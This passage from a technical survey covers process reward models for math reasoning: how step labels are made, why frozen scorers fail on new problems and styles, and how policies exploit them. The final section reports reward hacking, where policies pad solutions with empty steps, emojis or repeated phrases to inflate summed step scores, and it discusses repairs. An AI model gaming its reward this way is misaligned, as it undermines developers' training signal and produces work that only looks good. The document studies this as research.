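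The resulting PRM was only slightly better than the alternatives. Luo and colleagues had Google's Gemini Pro generate 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, then took a majority vote weighted by PRM scores. The vote was right on 69.4% of problems when the PRM was trained on OmegaPRM's labels and 67.6% when it was trained on PRM800K's. An unweighted vote was right on 67.2%. OmegaPRM still needs a known answer for every question.

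### Why sampled labels are noisy

A sampled label reflects the completer's chance of success rather than the step's correctness, so a wrong step can be labelled correct if the completer later recovers from it. For example, each continuation from Mia's faulty sum had a 0.20 probability of success. With eight continuations, there is an 83% chance that at least one succeeds and the wrong sum gets a hard label of 1.

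The opposite error happens when the completer is too weak to finish from a correct step. The next table uses an example in which the completer reaches the right answer 10% of the time from a wrong step and only 20% of the time from a correct one.

| Continuations | Chance that the wrong step gets a 1 | Chance that the correct step gets a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 41% |
| 8 | 57% | 17% |
| 16 | 81% | 3% |

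Extra continuations reduce one error and increase the other. As the sample grows, soft labels converge to the completer's success probability, which stays at 0.10 for the wrong step and 0.20 for the correct one.

Wang and colleagues marked 160 steps from school arithmetic problems by hand. Hard labels based on four attempts per step by a 70-billion-parameter completer agreed with 86% of these marks. Agreement fell with more attempts, which they attributed to wrong steps that happened to lead to right answers.

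Accuracy across the whole dataset is probably lower than 86%. The completer that labelled the training data had a tenth as many parameters as the one tested, and more than half of the solutions were to harder problems than those tested. Labels also got noticeably worse when the researchers removed the 160 steps' questions from the completer's training data, so labels for unfamiliar problems are likely to contain more errors.

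*SCAN* (2025) also traces the noise mainly to the completer's mistakes. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes sampled labels as highly sensitive to the model that writes the continuations, and adds that wrong steps get inflated labels when the completer corrects them. A more capable completer may therefore fail less often after correct steps but recover more often from wrong ones.

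### Sampled, model-judged and human labels compared

Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, encountered this noise while building their own PRM. They labelled solutions to about 500,000 questions with eight continuations per step. The resulting scorers were no better than a majority vote at picking right answers, and much worse at finding mistakes than a scorer trained on PRM800K.

The team then compared three sources of labels by training a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each. For the model-judged labels, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked every step of the same solutions used in the sampled set. The team tested each PRM on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The benchmark's F1 score, given here out of 100, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones.

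| Source of labels | Training examples | F1, school arithmetic | F1, hardest olympiad set | Average F1, four sets | Right answers, best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judgements | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Sampled labels did best on school arithmetic, where a completer rarely fails from a correct step. On the olympiad problems, the PRM trained on sampled labels found the first error in only 12% of flawed solutions and accepted only 54% of sound ones. For the PRM trained on human labels, the figures were 30% and 86%, but this lead may partly reflect the choice of solutions, since the human labels covered different ones. The other two sets of labels differ only in the labeller.

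The order reverses in the last column, although the differences there are small. Best-of-8 counts only final answers, so rejecting a right answer that rests on bad reasoning cannot raise a PRM's score and may lower it. Training on sampled labels encourages a PRM to accept such answers. Zhang and colleagues separately examined ProcessBench solutions with right answers and wrong steps. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's published labels located the error in 3.8% of them, and the one trained on PRM800K in 38.2%. This tenfold difference matters more than a point of best-of-8 accuracy to a developer worried about false positives, such as solutions with the Miracle Steps that outcome reward encourages.

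They combined two automatic labelling methods, keeping a solution only if the sampled labels and the judging model placed the first error at the same step. This consensus filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 examples, and the PRM trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judging model's labels. But filtering increases the computation needed for each label kept. With ten steps per solution and eight continuations per step, it means sampling 200 continuations for each solution kept, as well as running the judge.

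The extra labelling effort was worthwhile at larger scale. The team's final 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on filtered labels, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for its counterpart trained on PRM800K. Individual human labels may be better than machine labels, but PRM800K is small and covers only one dataset of problems, so enough filtered machine labels can still train a better PRM.

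Researchers disagree about whether to train on hard or soft labels. Wang and colleagues found little difference between them. Luo and colleagues' PRM classified 70.1% of steps correctly when trained on soft labels and 63.3% when trained on hard ones. Zhang and colleagues found little difference before filtering but a clear advantage for hard labels afterwards, perhaps because noise had hidden the advantage. They also tried requiring more than one successful continuation before labelling a step correct, and results got worse as that number increased.

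### Repeated verification without known answers

Sampled labels require questions with known answers. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement by having a model judge the steps. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model checked eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. It checked each solution 16 times, marking every step correct or incorrect, and a majority vote decided each step's label.

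To test the labels, the researchers labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's labels. The majority vote agreed with them on 89% of steps, and a single verification agreed on 76%. If errors in the 16 verifications were independent and every step were equally hard, a majority would be right about 99% of the time. The shortfall suggests that the model misjudges some steps in most of its verifications, and voting cannot correct those errors.

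A PRM trained on the voted labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 for one trained on single verifications. It also beat a PRM trained on labels from the same verifier when it had been shown the correct answer, which scored 66.4. Rahman and colleagues explain that seeing the answer biased the verifier, which marked flawed steps as correct in solutions that reached the right answer and sound steps as wrong in solutions that didn't.

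The number of verifications depends on the number of solutions rather than the number of steps. The 15 solutions in the earlier example would need 240 verifications instead of 1,200 continuations, though a verification that comments on every step can be longer than a typical continuation. The method still needs a model that can judge the steps reliably. Labels from a weaker verifier, with 14 billion parameters, gave a score of 65.1 on the benchmark. The researchers tested only mathematics, and policies they later trained against their PRMs learned to exploit some of the reward schemes.

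### Labels from a model's internal routing

Deriving step scores from numbers the model already computes would cost even less. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks, called experts. For each token, a component called a router assigns every expert a probability and activates only the few with the highest probabilities. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the total probability of the activated experts as a sign of how reliable a step is. This total is high when the router concentrates probability on a few experts and low when it spreads probability widely.

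They average this quantity over the layers of the model and compute three statistics for each step: its mean over the whole step (M), its mean over the first tokens (H), and its standard deviation within the step (D). After rescaling each statistic to run from 0 to 1 within the solution, they define

routing confidence = M + H − D.

The researchers then trained an ordinary PRM to predict these scores from the text alone, so it can score solutions by models that have no experts. Producing the labels requires a strong mixture-of-experts model whose routing the developer can read, but no continuations, known answers or separate verifier. Models available only through a company's interface therefore can't be used to produce them. Using a stronger model to produce the labels improved results by an average of 2.0 points, compared with 0.9 points from using a larger PRM.

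Rescaling makes the scores relative, which limits their use because every solution has steps that look weak by comparison, even if all its steps are correct. The evidence that routing tracks step quality also comes mostly from agreement with existing PRMs, which themselves make mistakes.

In the main test, the PRM picked the weakest step of a solution and the policy rewrote everything from that step on. Averaged over five policies and six benchmarks, results were 2.6 points better than with a PRM trained on sampled labels. Relative scores are enough for choosing where to restart, but a training reward also has to compare different solutions.

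A more direct check sampled rewrites from every step of failed solutions to estimate the best restart point. It found a modest signal: routing confidence picked a best step 58% of the time, compared with 51% for a random choice. The check used the routing of three smaller models rather than the stronger one that supplied the PRM's labels.

### Learning where the blame belongs

Outcome labels are available wherever a checker exists, so several methods try to turn them into step labels without sampling. The simplest gives every prefix the label of the whole solution. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes this as more data-efficient than sampling continuations but less accurate. Zheng and colleagues list a similar method, FreePRM, which gives steps provisional labels based on whether the final answer was right.

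*The Weakest Link Tells It All*, published in June 2026, lets the PRM learn which steps to blame. The PRM estimates for each prefix the probability p that it contains an error. A formula combines these estimates into one prediction for the solution, and training compares that prediction with the answer checker's result. Since one error is enough to spoil a solution, the formula gives the most suspicious prefixes the most weight:

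prediction = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α).

The parameter α controls how concentrated the weights are. Suppose the PRM gives the five prefixes of Mia's solution error probabilities of 0.02, 0.03, 0.94, 0.90 and 0.92. Their plain average is 0.56, which badly understates the chance that the solution is wrong. With α = 1 the prediction is 0.73, and with α = 0.2 it is 0.91, close to the maximum of 0.94.

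In preliminary experiments, using the maximum itself turned the PRM into an outcome reward model. The last prefix contains the whole solution, so the PRM could predict the outcome from that prefix alone and learn nothing about the earlier ones. The softer weights give every prefix some of the training signal.

The PRM can learn which steps are sound because sound steps also appear in successful solutions, where marking them as wrong would make the prediction wrong. The paper proves that, for a small enough α, the true labels are essentially the only ones that minimise the average loss. The proof assumes that no group of sound prefixes appears overwhelmingly in failed solutions, and that a solution counts as correct only if every step is correct. False positives violate the second assumption.

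With a 7-billion-parameter model and the Math-Shepherd solutions, the method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench. PRMs trained on sampled labels of the kinds used in Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM scored 27.8 and 30.8, respectively. The method needed only final-answer labels and no continuations, but it still scored well below PRMs trained on human step labels.

The remaining gap may come more from inaccurate outcome labels than from missing step labels. The researchers also reduced PRM800K's human step labels to one label per solution, so that solutions with right answers but faulty steps no longer counted as correct. The method then performed nearly as well as a PRM trained on all the step labels, but only with a well-chosen α. A developer with only an answer checker would not have outcome labels this accurate.

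### Keeping labels up to date

The policy changes during training, but the labels describe solutions that an earlier policy wrote. This is a harder problem than the price of the labels, which a developer with enough money could pay once. Wang and colleagues saw a possible sign of it after training a policy against their PRM. On 500 MATH problems, choosing solutions with the PRM beat a majority vote by 37.3% to 35.1% before training, but lost by 41.1% to 42.3% afterwards. They suspected that the original PRM was no longer good enough for the improved policy. The reversal amounts to only a few problems, and the PRM stayed ahead on school arithmetic.

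Labelling every new batch would take far more labels than any existing human-labelled dataset contains. R1-Zero's training had 10,400 updates, each using 512 solutions, so PRM800K's 75,000 labelled solutions would cover only 146 updates. The table shows the work needed to label one batch if every solution had ten steps, though R1-Zero's long solutions would have far more.

| Source of labels | Work for 512 solutions | Known answers required? |
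|---|---|---|
| People | Up to 5,120 marks | No |
| Continuations after every step | 40,960 continuations | Yes |
| Binary search | Up to 16,384 continuations | Yes |
| Repeated verification | 8,192 verifications | No |
| Expert routing | 512 readings by a mixture-of-experts model | No |
| Learned credit assignment | 512 answer checks | Yes |

At 30 seconds per mark, people would need about 43 hours of work to label each batch, and training would have to wait for them. Sampling continuations is faster, but it would take 80 times as many model runs as generating the solutions did. Although the PRM still has to be retrained, learned credit assignment uses only the answer checks that outcome reward already requires. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* therefore suggests that its method would suit a scorer updated along with the policy, but leaves the experiment to future work. The same concern about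 labelling effort motivated PRIME. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME updates its step scorer during training from the answer labels of the policy's latest solutions.

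## Why a fixed step scorer fails on unfamiliar reasoning

A frozen PRM can become unreliable even if nobody tries to exploit it. Its training labels cover certain problems, subjects and ways of writing, and some also depend on what one policy could do when the labels were made. Four kinds of change can take it outside what it learned.

| What changes | Example | How researchers measure the effect |
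|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | A PRM trained on easier mathematics scores olympiad solutions | How well it finds the first wrong step as problems get harder |
| Subject | A PRM trained on mathematics scores legal reasoning | How often it picks a right answer from several solutions |
| Style | A PRM trained on tidy solutions scores long ones full of second thoughts | Whether accuracy rises or falls when the PRM chooses each step |
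| Policy | The policy now succeeds from prefixes where it used to fail | The gap between the PRM's score and the policy's current success rate |

These changes often happen together. Reinforcement learning makes a policy more capable and changes how it writes, and developers then give it harder problems.

### Harder problems

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests error-finding at different levels of difficulty. The researchers collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiads. Experts with doctoral-level mathematical training looked for the first wrong step in each solution. If the first three experts did not agree, the researchers brought in up to two more. They discarded the solution if no three experts agreed, which happened about 30% of the time.

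A PRM's answer on this test is the first step it scores as wrong. The researchers also tested critics, which are general language models prompted to name the first faulty step in a solution. These were some of the F1 scores at the benchmark's release in December 2024.

| Scorer | School arithmetic | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
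| Skywork PRM, the best open one | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| The researchers' own PRM, trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o as critic | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview as critic | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini as critic | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

All the models did worse on Omni-MATH than on school arithmetic, but Skywork's PRM lost 50 points and o1-mini only 11. Omni-MATH is a harder test, partly because its flawed solutions have about nine steps to check, compared with about five in the arithmetic set. The experts found it harder too, as the first three agreed on 67% of the flawed arithmetic solutions but only 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones. Skywork's PRM was also at a disadvantage because the researchers had set its cut-off between right and wrong steps to suit the arithmetic problems. But o1-mini was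 tested on the same solutions, so the test's difficulty cannot explain most of Skywork's decline.

Zheng and colleagues suspect that the scorers fail because of their training labels. Methods like Math-Shepherd's treat a right answer as evidence that the steps before it were sound, but this evidence gets weaker as problems get harder. Among solutions with right answers, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% on school arithmetic, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The PRM trained on human labels scored 24 points lower on the hardest set than on the easiest, about half the drop of Skywork's PRM.

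PRMs have improved since then. The 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered labels scores 73.5, above GPT-4o's result but well below o1-mini's from 2024. It was still the strongest overall in a September 2026 comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, although that paper's own method beat it on MATH. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, also from September 2026, describes finding errors as difficult even for strong PRMs and critics.

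### Other subjects

Most evidence in favour of PRMs comes from mathematics. To test whether it holds in other subjects, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions in 14 subjects that include law, history and engineering. They trained PRMs and ORMs both as direct scorers, which return a number immediately, and as generative scorers, which first write out a check of the solution. All started from the same 14-billion-parameter model and were trained on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions in all 14 subjects.

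The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly when each scorer picks one of 16 solutions. The last column gives the percentage for which at least one of the 16 was right.

| Policy | Majority vote | Direct ORM | Direct PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM | Any right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 84.2 |
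| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 85.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 90.2 |

The direct PRM beat the direct ORM when the researchers ran a similar comparison on mathematics. It had no lead across 14 subjects, where the generative ORM was the best scorer for every policy.

One explanation Lee and colleagues give is that longer solutions give a PRM more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a PRM wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, independently of one another. It will accept a fully sound five-step solution 90% of the time, but a 50-step one only 36% of the time. Lee and colleagues prove a version of this, in which a PRM's expected squared error on a logarithmic scale grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays bounded. However, the proof assumes that the random part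 of the ORM's error does not grow with length, which is much of what is in dispute. The data support the theory better for generative PRMs, whose advantage over a majority vote shrank in subjects with longer solutions (a correlation of −0.61), than for direct PRMs, which showed almost no relationship (−0.06).

Poor labels are another possible explanation. The mathematics PRMs learned from human labels, while a language model labelled the steps in the other subjects. The direct PRM was also very sensitive to random errors that the researchers added to the human labels. However, relabelling with Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced 60% of the step labels and raised the direct PRM's result by only one point. Either Gemini's labels were not much better or label noise is a small part of the problem.

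These scorers had all seen every subject in training, so the table does not show how they perform on a new one. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) tested this by applying mathematics PRMs to three sets of logic problems. A small policy scored 54.2%, 33.4% and 25.4% when a PRM trained on sampled continuations chose among eight solutions. The scores were 4 to 7 points higher when the PRM's training labels were based on how informative each step was about the answer. How well a PRM transfers to a new subject therefore depends partly on how its developers made the labels.

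### Another style of writing

Reasoning models write long solutions in which they check their work, change approach and start again. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a PRM can guide such models. At each step, the policy proposed five continuations and the program kept the one that Zhang and colleagues' PRM scored highest.

The paper tests guidance on four ordinary mathematical models and three reasoning models, using three benchmarks. Guidance helped the ordinary models in all 12 tests, in one case raising accuracy from 11% to 19.5%. It lowered the reasoning models' accuracy in eight of nine tests, by 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. In the ninth, which the paper's headline omits, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B rose from 24% to 41.5% on OlympiadBench, even though at least one of four unguided attempts was right on only 32% of the problems.

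Reasoning models also have less to gain from guidance if their attempts at the same problem mostly all succeed or all fail. Qwen3-8B solved 74% of one test set with a single attempt and 75% with four, so even a perfect choice among its four attempts would have added only about one percentage point. This could explain why guidance didn't improve results, but not why it would make them worse.

Dontsov and colleagues used linear probes to find out what the PRM was responding to. These are simple formulas that predict a quantity from a network's internal activity at one layer. On ordinary solutions, probes on early layers could hardly predict the PRM's final score, and predictions improved only in the later half of the network. On reasoning models' text, probes on every layer from the second onwards explained more than 60% of the variation in scores. The researchers take this as a sign that the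 PRM reacts to the surface of such text.

They then trained sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into thousands of separate features, only a few of them active at a time. In a middle layer, they found 50 features that were much more active on reasoning models' text than on ordinary solutions. Ten responded to mathematical content or to the structure of a mathematical argument. The other 40 responded to formatting such as spacing, special characters and punctuation.

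The 80% figure does not mean that 80% of the PRM's score depends on formatting. The researchers selected features that distinguish two kinds of text, and formatting is an obvious difference between them, so a PRM that judged well might also contain many such features. They did not report switching the features off to see whether the scores changed. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that features selected by a similar contrast in ordinary language models were highly sensitive to inserted tokens, so this selection method may favour surface features in any model. The formatting result also comes from a single PRM. Some changes of style seem harmless, since *Reward Under Attack* reports that rewording a correct solution barely changes its score.

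PRMs' training offers a more direct explanation for their trouble with self-correction. Suppose Mia's solution continued after the wrong sum with "Wait, 12 + 30 is 42" and reached the right answer of 8 dollars. Human labels stop at the wrong sum and prefix labels mark everything after it as faulty, so neither gives the PRM an example of a successful correction. If the program then multiplies the step scores or takes the lowest, a score of 0.06 for the wrong sum caps the whole solution's score at 0.06.

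Lee and colleagues tested this on ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, which they call "aha" solutions. PRMs did much worse than ORMs at recognising that the answers were right, and larger PRMs did worse than smaller ones. But Zheng and colleagues present the same 521 solutions, 15.3% of the benchmark, as evidence of bad reasoning behind right answers. Some of the solutions recover from the wrong step, while others reach the right answer by luck. A PRM should reject the lucky ones, but this test counts that as an error. The result therefore matters more to developers who want right answers than to those who want sound reasoning.

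### A changed policy

Labels made from sampled continuations can go out of date even if they were perfect at first. They measure one policy's chance of success, so if the policy improves, the right score for the same text changes.

Suppose a policy can validly start a geometry problem by writing the points as complex numbers or by placing them on a coordinate grid. Before training, it usually makes a mistake with complex numbers, but training teaches it to handle them. A PRM that learned the policy's original success probabilities exactly would still return those probabilities after training, so it would score the complex-number start too low.

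| Prefix | Success probability, old policy (and frozen score) | Success probability, new policy |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| The problem, then complex numbers | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The problem, then a coordinate grid | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A search guided by the frozen scores would drop the complex-number prefix, even though the new policy succeeds from it nine times in ten. If a developer rewards each step by the change in success probability, the frozen scorer gives −0.3 for choosing complex numbers and +0.1 for choosing the grid, but the correct rewards for the new policy are +0.2 and −0.1. Because both signs are wrong, the step rewards push the policy away from what is now its better method.

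Correctness labels don't change with the policy. Both opening steps are valid whichever policy continues from them, and 12 + 30 = 43 stays wrong however good the policy becomes at recovering from it. A developer can keep using old correctness labels, but the PRM trained on them may become less accurate, because the new policy may write steps unlike those in the PRM's training data.

Setlur and colleagues keep step scores from becoming outdated in a different way, by basing them on a separate prover that stays fixed while the policy trains.

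Checking a PRM against the current policy takes a lot of sampling. The procedure in *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) generates eight solutions per question, samples eight continuations from every prefix, and compares the share that succeed with the PRM's score. With ten-step solutions, that is 640 continuations per question. The paper then fine-tunes the PRM to match the measured success rates, but a developer would have to repeat the process as the policy changed.

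The MMLU-Pro results suggest that a stronger policy can be a problem for correctness scorers as well. For both Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B, the share of questions with at least one right solution was 18.2 points higher than the majority-vote accuracy. The direct PRM gained 6.3 of those points for Gemma but only 0.6 for Llama-3.1-70B. It had learned from a much weaker Llama model, and a stronger policy's remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot. Llama-3.1-70B had also supplied the step labels, so the PRM may miss the same errors it does.

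### A bias towards approving steps

When a PRM cannot classify an unfamiliar step reliably, its training biases it towards a passing score. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct, although only 14.2% of complete solutions are. A PRM that had learned only the proportion of correct steps would score every step 0.73, above the usual cut-off of 0.5.

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, trace a systematic error to this imbalance. On PRMBench, a test of step-by-step judgement, Zhang and colleagues' PRM accepted 95% of correct steps but also 69% of wrong ones. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), three PRMs and one other judging model correctly assessed 70% to 94% of solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong, but only 42% to 68% of those in which bad reasoning came with a right answer. Checking the answer does not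 reveal the bad reasoning in this second group. The models usually caught circular arguments, but they noticed missing reasoning in only 18% to 49% of cases.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that wrongly approving a solution is worse than wrongly rejecting one. Suppose a scorer gives each solution a yes or a no and the program picks at random among those it approves. Let p be the share of solutions that are right, α the share of wrong ones it approves and β the share of right ones it rejects. With enough samples, the chance that the chosen solution is right approaches

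p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α].

If p is 0.2, α is 0.3 and β is zero, the limit is 45%, however many samples are drawn. If α is zero, the limit is 100% even when β is high, so wrong rejections only increase the number of samples needed. The paper proves these two cases. But real scorers make both errors, and then wrong rejections lower the limit too. With p still at 0.2 and α at 0.3, raising β to 0.5 lowers the limit to 29%.

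The proposed remedy, PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of next steps for the same prefix, one right and one wrong. It minimises −log σ(r₊ − r₋), where r₊ is the right step's score, r₋ is the wrong step's score, and σ maps their difference to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as r₊ rises relative to r₋, so the PRM learns to rank steps instead of labelling each one separately.

PRM800K yielded only about 26,000 such pairs. To get roughly 220,000, the researchers also treated later steps from the same solution as wrong continuations of the current prefix. After "The pens cost 12 dollars", for example, "The change is 8 dollars" would count as wrong because it comes too early. This needs no new human labels, but it may train the PRM to give low scores to a policy that has learned to skip obvious steps.

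PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but the share of correct steps rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. Comparing steps seems to matter more than the amount of data. Training on 12,000 pairs lowered the share of wrong steps accepted to 61.1%, while training on 132,000 examples with the usual separate labels lowered it only to 67.0%. In best-of-N tests, the gains were especially large for solutions by a Llama model, whose writing was less familiar to a PRM built on Qwen.

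The researchers also used each scorer to train a small policy. The policy trained with PRISM's rewards reached 42.5% accuracy on school arithmetic, compared with 31.2% for the one trained with the original PRM, but scored slightly lower on two of the harder benchmarks. They left the untrained policy out of this comparison, so the results show how the scorers compare but not whether either one improved the policy.

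### Other repairs that leave the scorer fixed

PRISM makes better use of existing labels. Other repairs add training data or give the scorer more information when it evaluates a step. They can improve its assessment of correctness, but none updates an old success probability when the policy changes.

The most obvious fix is wider training data. When Lee and colleagues trained scorers on one subject at a time, the direct PRMs and ORMs did much worse in that subject than scorers trained on all 14. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) creates new training errors automatically by training a generator to write faulty reasoning that the PRM scores as correct, while the PRM learns to detect it. Compared with the strongest other PRM, theirs raised the accuracy of the models it guided by 3.4 percentage points on average and by 5.3 on tasks unlike the training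 data. It can still miss kinds of error that the generator never produces.

A retrieval-based PRM retrieves similar problems and solutions and uses them as input along with the solution it is scoring. Developers can add examples to its collection without retraining it. This should help most with new topics for which worked examples already exist. It helps less with a new style of reasoning, because a collection of tidy solutions contains nothing similar to a long, self-correcting one.

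Generative PRMs, such as those in *GenPRM* (2025) and *R-PRM* (2025), write out an analysis before they judge a step. Critics also beat PRMs on ProcessBench this way. However, Agrawal and colleagues' figures for PRMBench show that writing the analysis first does not always make a scorer more accurate overall.

| Scorer | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
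| Zhang and colleagues' PRM | 95.4% | 30.7% | 63.0% |
| The same PRM after PRISM training | 87.3% | 52.9% | 70.1% |
| ThinkPRM, generative | 83.3% | 50.9% | 67.1% |
| GenPRM, generative | 52.3% | 73.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o as critic | 82.9% | 58.2% | 70.6% |

GenPRM caught far more wrong steps than Zhang and colleagues' PRM, but it rejected nearly half of the correct ones, so its average was about the same. ThinkPRM improved the average, but PRISM improved it more without any written analysis.

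Generative PRMs also need written checks to learn from, and the usual way of collecting them introduces another distribution shift. Lee and colleagues had a language model write the checks and kept only those whose step verdicts matched the labels. Long solutions have more steps where a mismatch can occur, so the filter removed many of them. It kept 28% of the checks overall and 13.5% in engineering. The generative PRM then had to score solutions longer than most of those it was trained on. A looser filter kept 45.5% of the checks but raised the result by only 0.6 points.

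Written checks are also slow. In the same study, the generative PRM took about 60 times as long per solution as a direct scorer, and the generative ORM took more than 110 times as long. A developer may accept that delay when choosing among 16 solutions, but training at R1-Zero's scale would require millions of such checks.

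## How a policy exploits a fixed step scorer, and repairs that keep it fixed

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring solutions more common, whether or not their scores are accurate. If a frozen PRM overrates a type of wrong solution, the policy will produce more of that type and the PRM will keep overrating it. The problem comes partly from the PRM's scoring errors and often also from the rule that turns step scores into a reward, which developers can change without retraining the PRM.

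### Why training finds a scorer's mistakes

Suppose a PRM gives high scores to 60% of right solutions and only 2% of wrong ones. If the policy solves 60% of a set of problems, 10,000 solutions will include 3,600 right ones with high scores and 80 wrong ones with high scores, so 98% of the high-scoring solutions are right. If the policy solves only 1%, the high-scoring solutions will be 60 right ones and 198 wrong ones, so 77% of them are wrong. The PRM's error rates on right and wrong solutions are the same in both cases, but on the hard problems training mostly reinforces wrong solutions, and any pattern they share will become more common.

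Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how this plays out for models of human preferences. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised against the smaller ones. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, they found that these formulas fitted the gain in the large model's score:

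best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β is how quickly the small model's errors offset that improvement. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-N does best at d = 2, which takes about 150 samples per question. It loses the whole gain at d = 4, but that would take 24 million samples. Reinforcement learning can reach such distances with much less compute.

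In their experiments, penalising divergence worked much like stopping early. *Reward Under Attack* summarises another of their findings, that larger reward models delay the decline but do not prevent it. PRMs add another risk, because developers must choose how to combine the step scores, and some methods are easy to exploit.

### Rewards for padding

The obvious way to use step scores in training is to add them up. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tried this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 policy and a PRM trained on sampled continuations. They kept the answer checker, which gave 5 points for a right answer, and added the PRM score for each step, which was at most 1. Six extra steps scored at 0.9 therefore added 5.4 points, more than a right answer did.

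The policy learned to write many short steps that did no mathematics, such as "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98) and "Find known numbers" (0.97). Later it wrote steps of a single word or emoji. The PRM gave the emoji only 0.20, but because the step scores were summed, even that low score increased the total. One such solution scored 146 points.

In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) saw similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on step scores alone. In one solution, the policy set up an arithmetic series correctly and then repeatedly wrote "Sum of the first 9 terms". The policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

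Gao, Xu and colleagues tested two repairs. Let pₖ be the PRM's score for step k of a K-step solution. Their Clip rule chooses a threshold η and sets the reward for each step to

min(pₖ − η, 0).

A step that scores above the threshold gets zero and a worse one gets a penalty, so no step can add to the total. Their Delta rule sets the reward to

- pₖ − pₖ₊₁ for every step before the last two
- pₖ for the second-to-last step
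- 0 for the last step, which the answer checker already covers.

The algorithm credits each step with all the rewards from that point on. The intermediate scores cancel, leaving step k with pₖ plus the reward for the answer, so each step is judged on its own score, however many steps follow. The order of subtraction therefore only looks backwards when a step earns less because the next one is better.

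The next table applies these rules to a solution with step scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.90, and to a padded version with three more steps at 0.90.

| Rule | Total for four steps | Total for seven steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.55 | 6.25 |
| Clip, with η = 0.85 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Delta | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Only summing the step scores rewards padding. A fixed penalty per step would not reliably fix this, because a penalty of 0.5 still leaves a gain of 0.4 for every step that scores 0.9. When Gao, Xu and colleagues built padded solutions by hand, a per-step penalty and a length correction could each still rank the padded version above the correct original.

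The policy solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems before training. The results after training were as follows.

| Reward added to the answer checker's | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None | 30.6% |
| ORM score | 30.6% |
| Sum of PRM scores | 11.2% |
| Clip | 30.3% |
| Delta | 30.7% |
| Clip, then Delta | 31.4% |

The 11.2% comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because the policy got much worse after that. All four PRM rows use the same PRM, so the collapse came from summing its scores. The repairs mainly undid this damage, and their best result was less than one point above answer checks alone. The combined rule also improved five other Qwen policies on nearly every measure.

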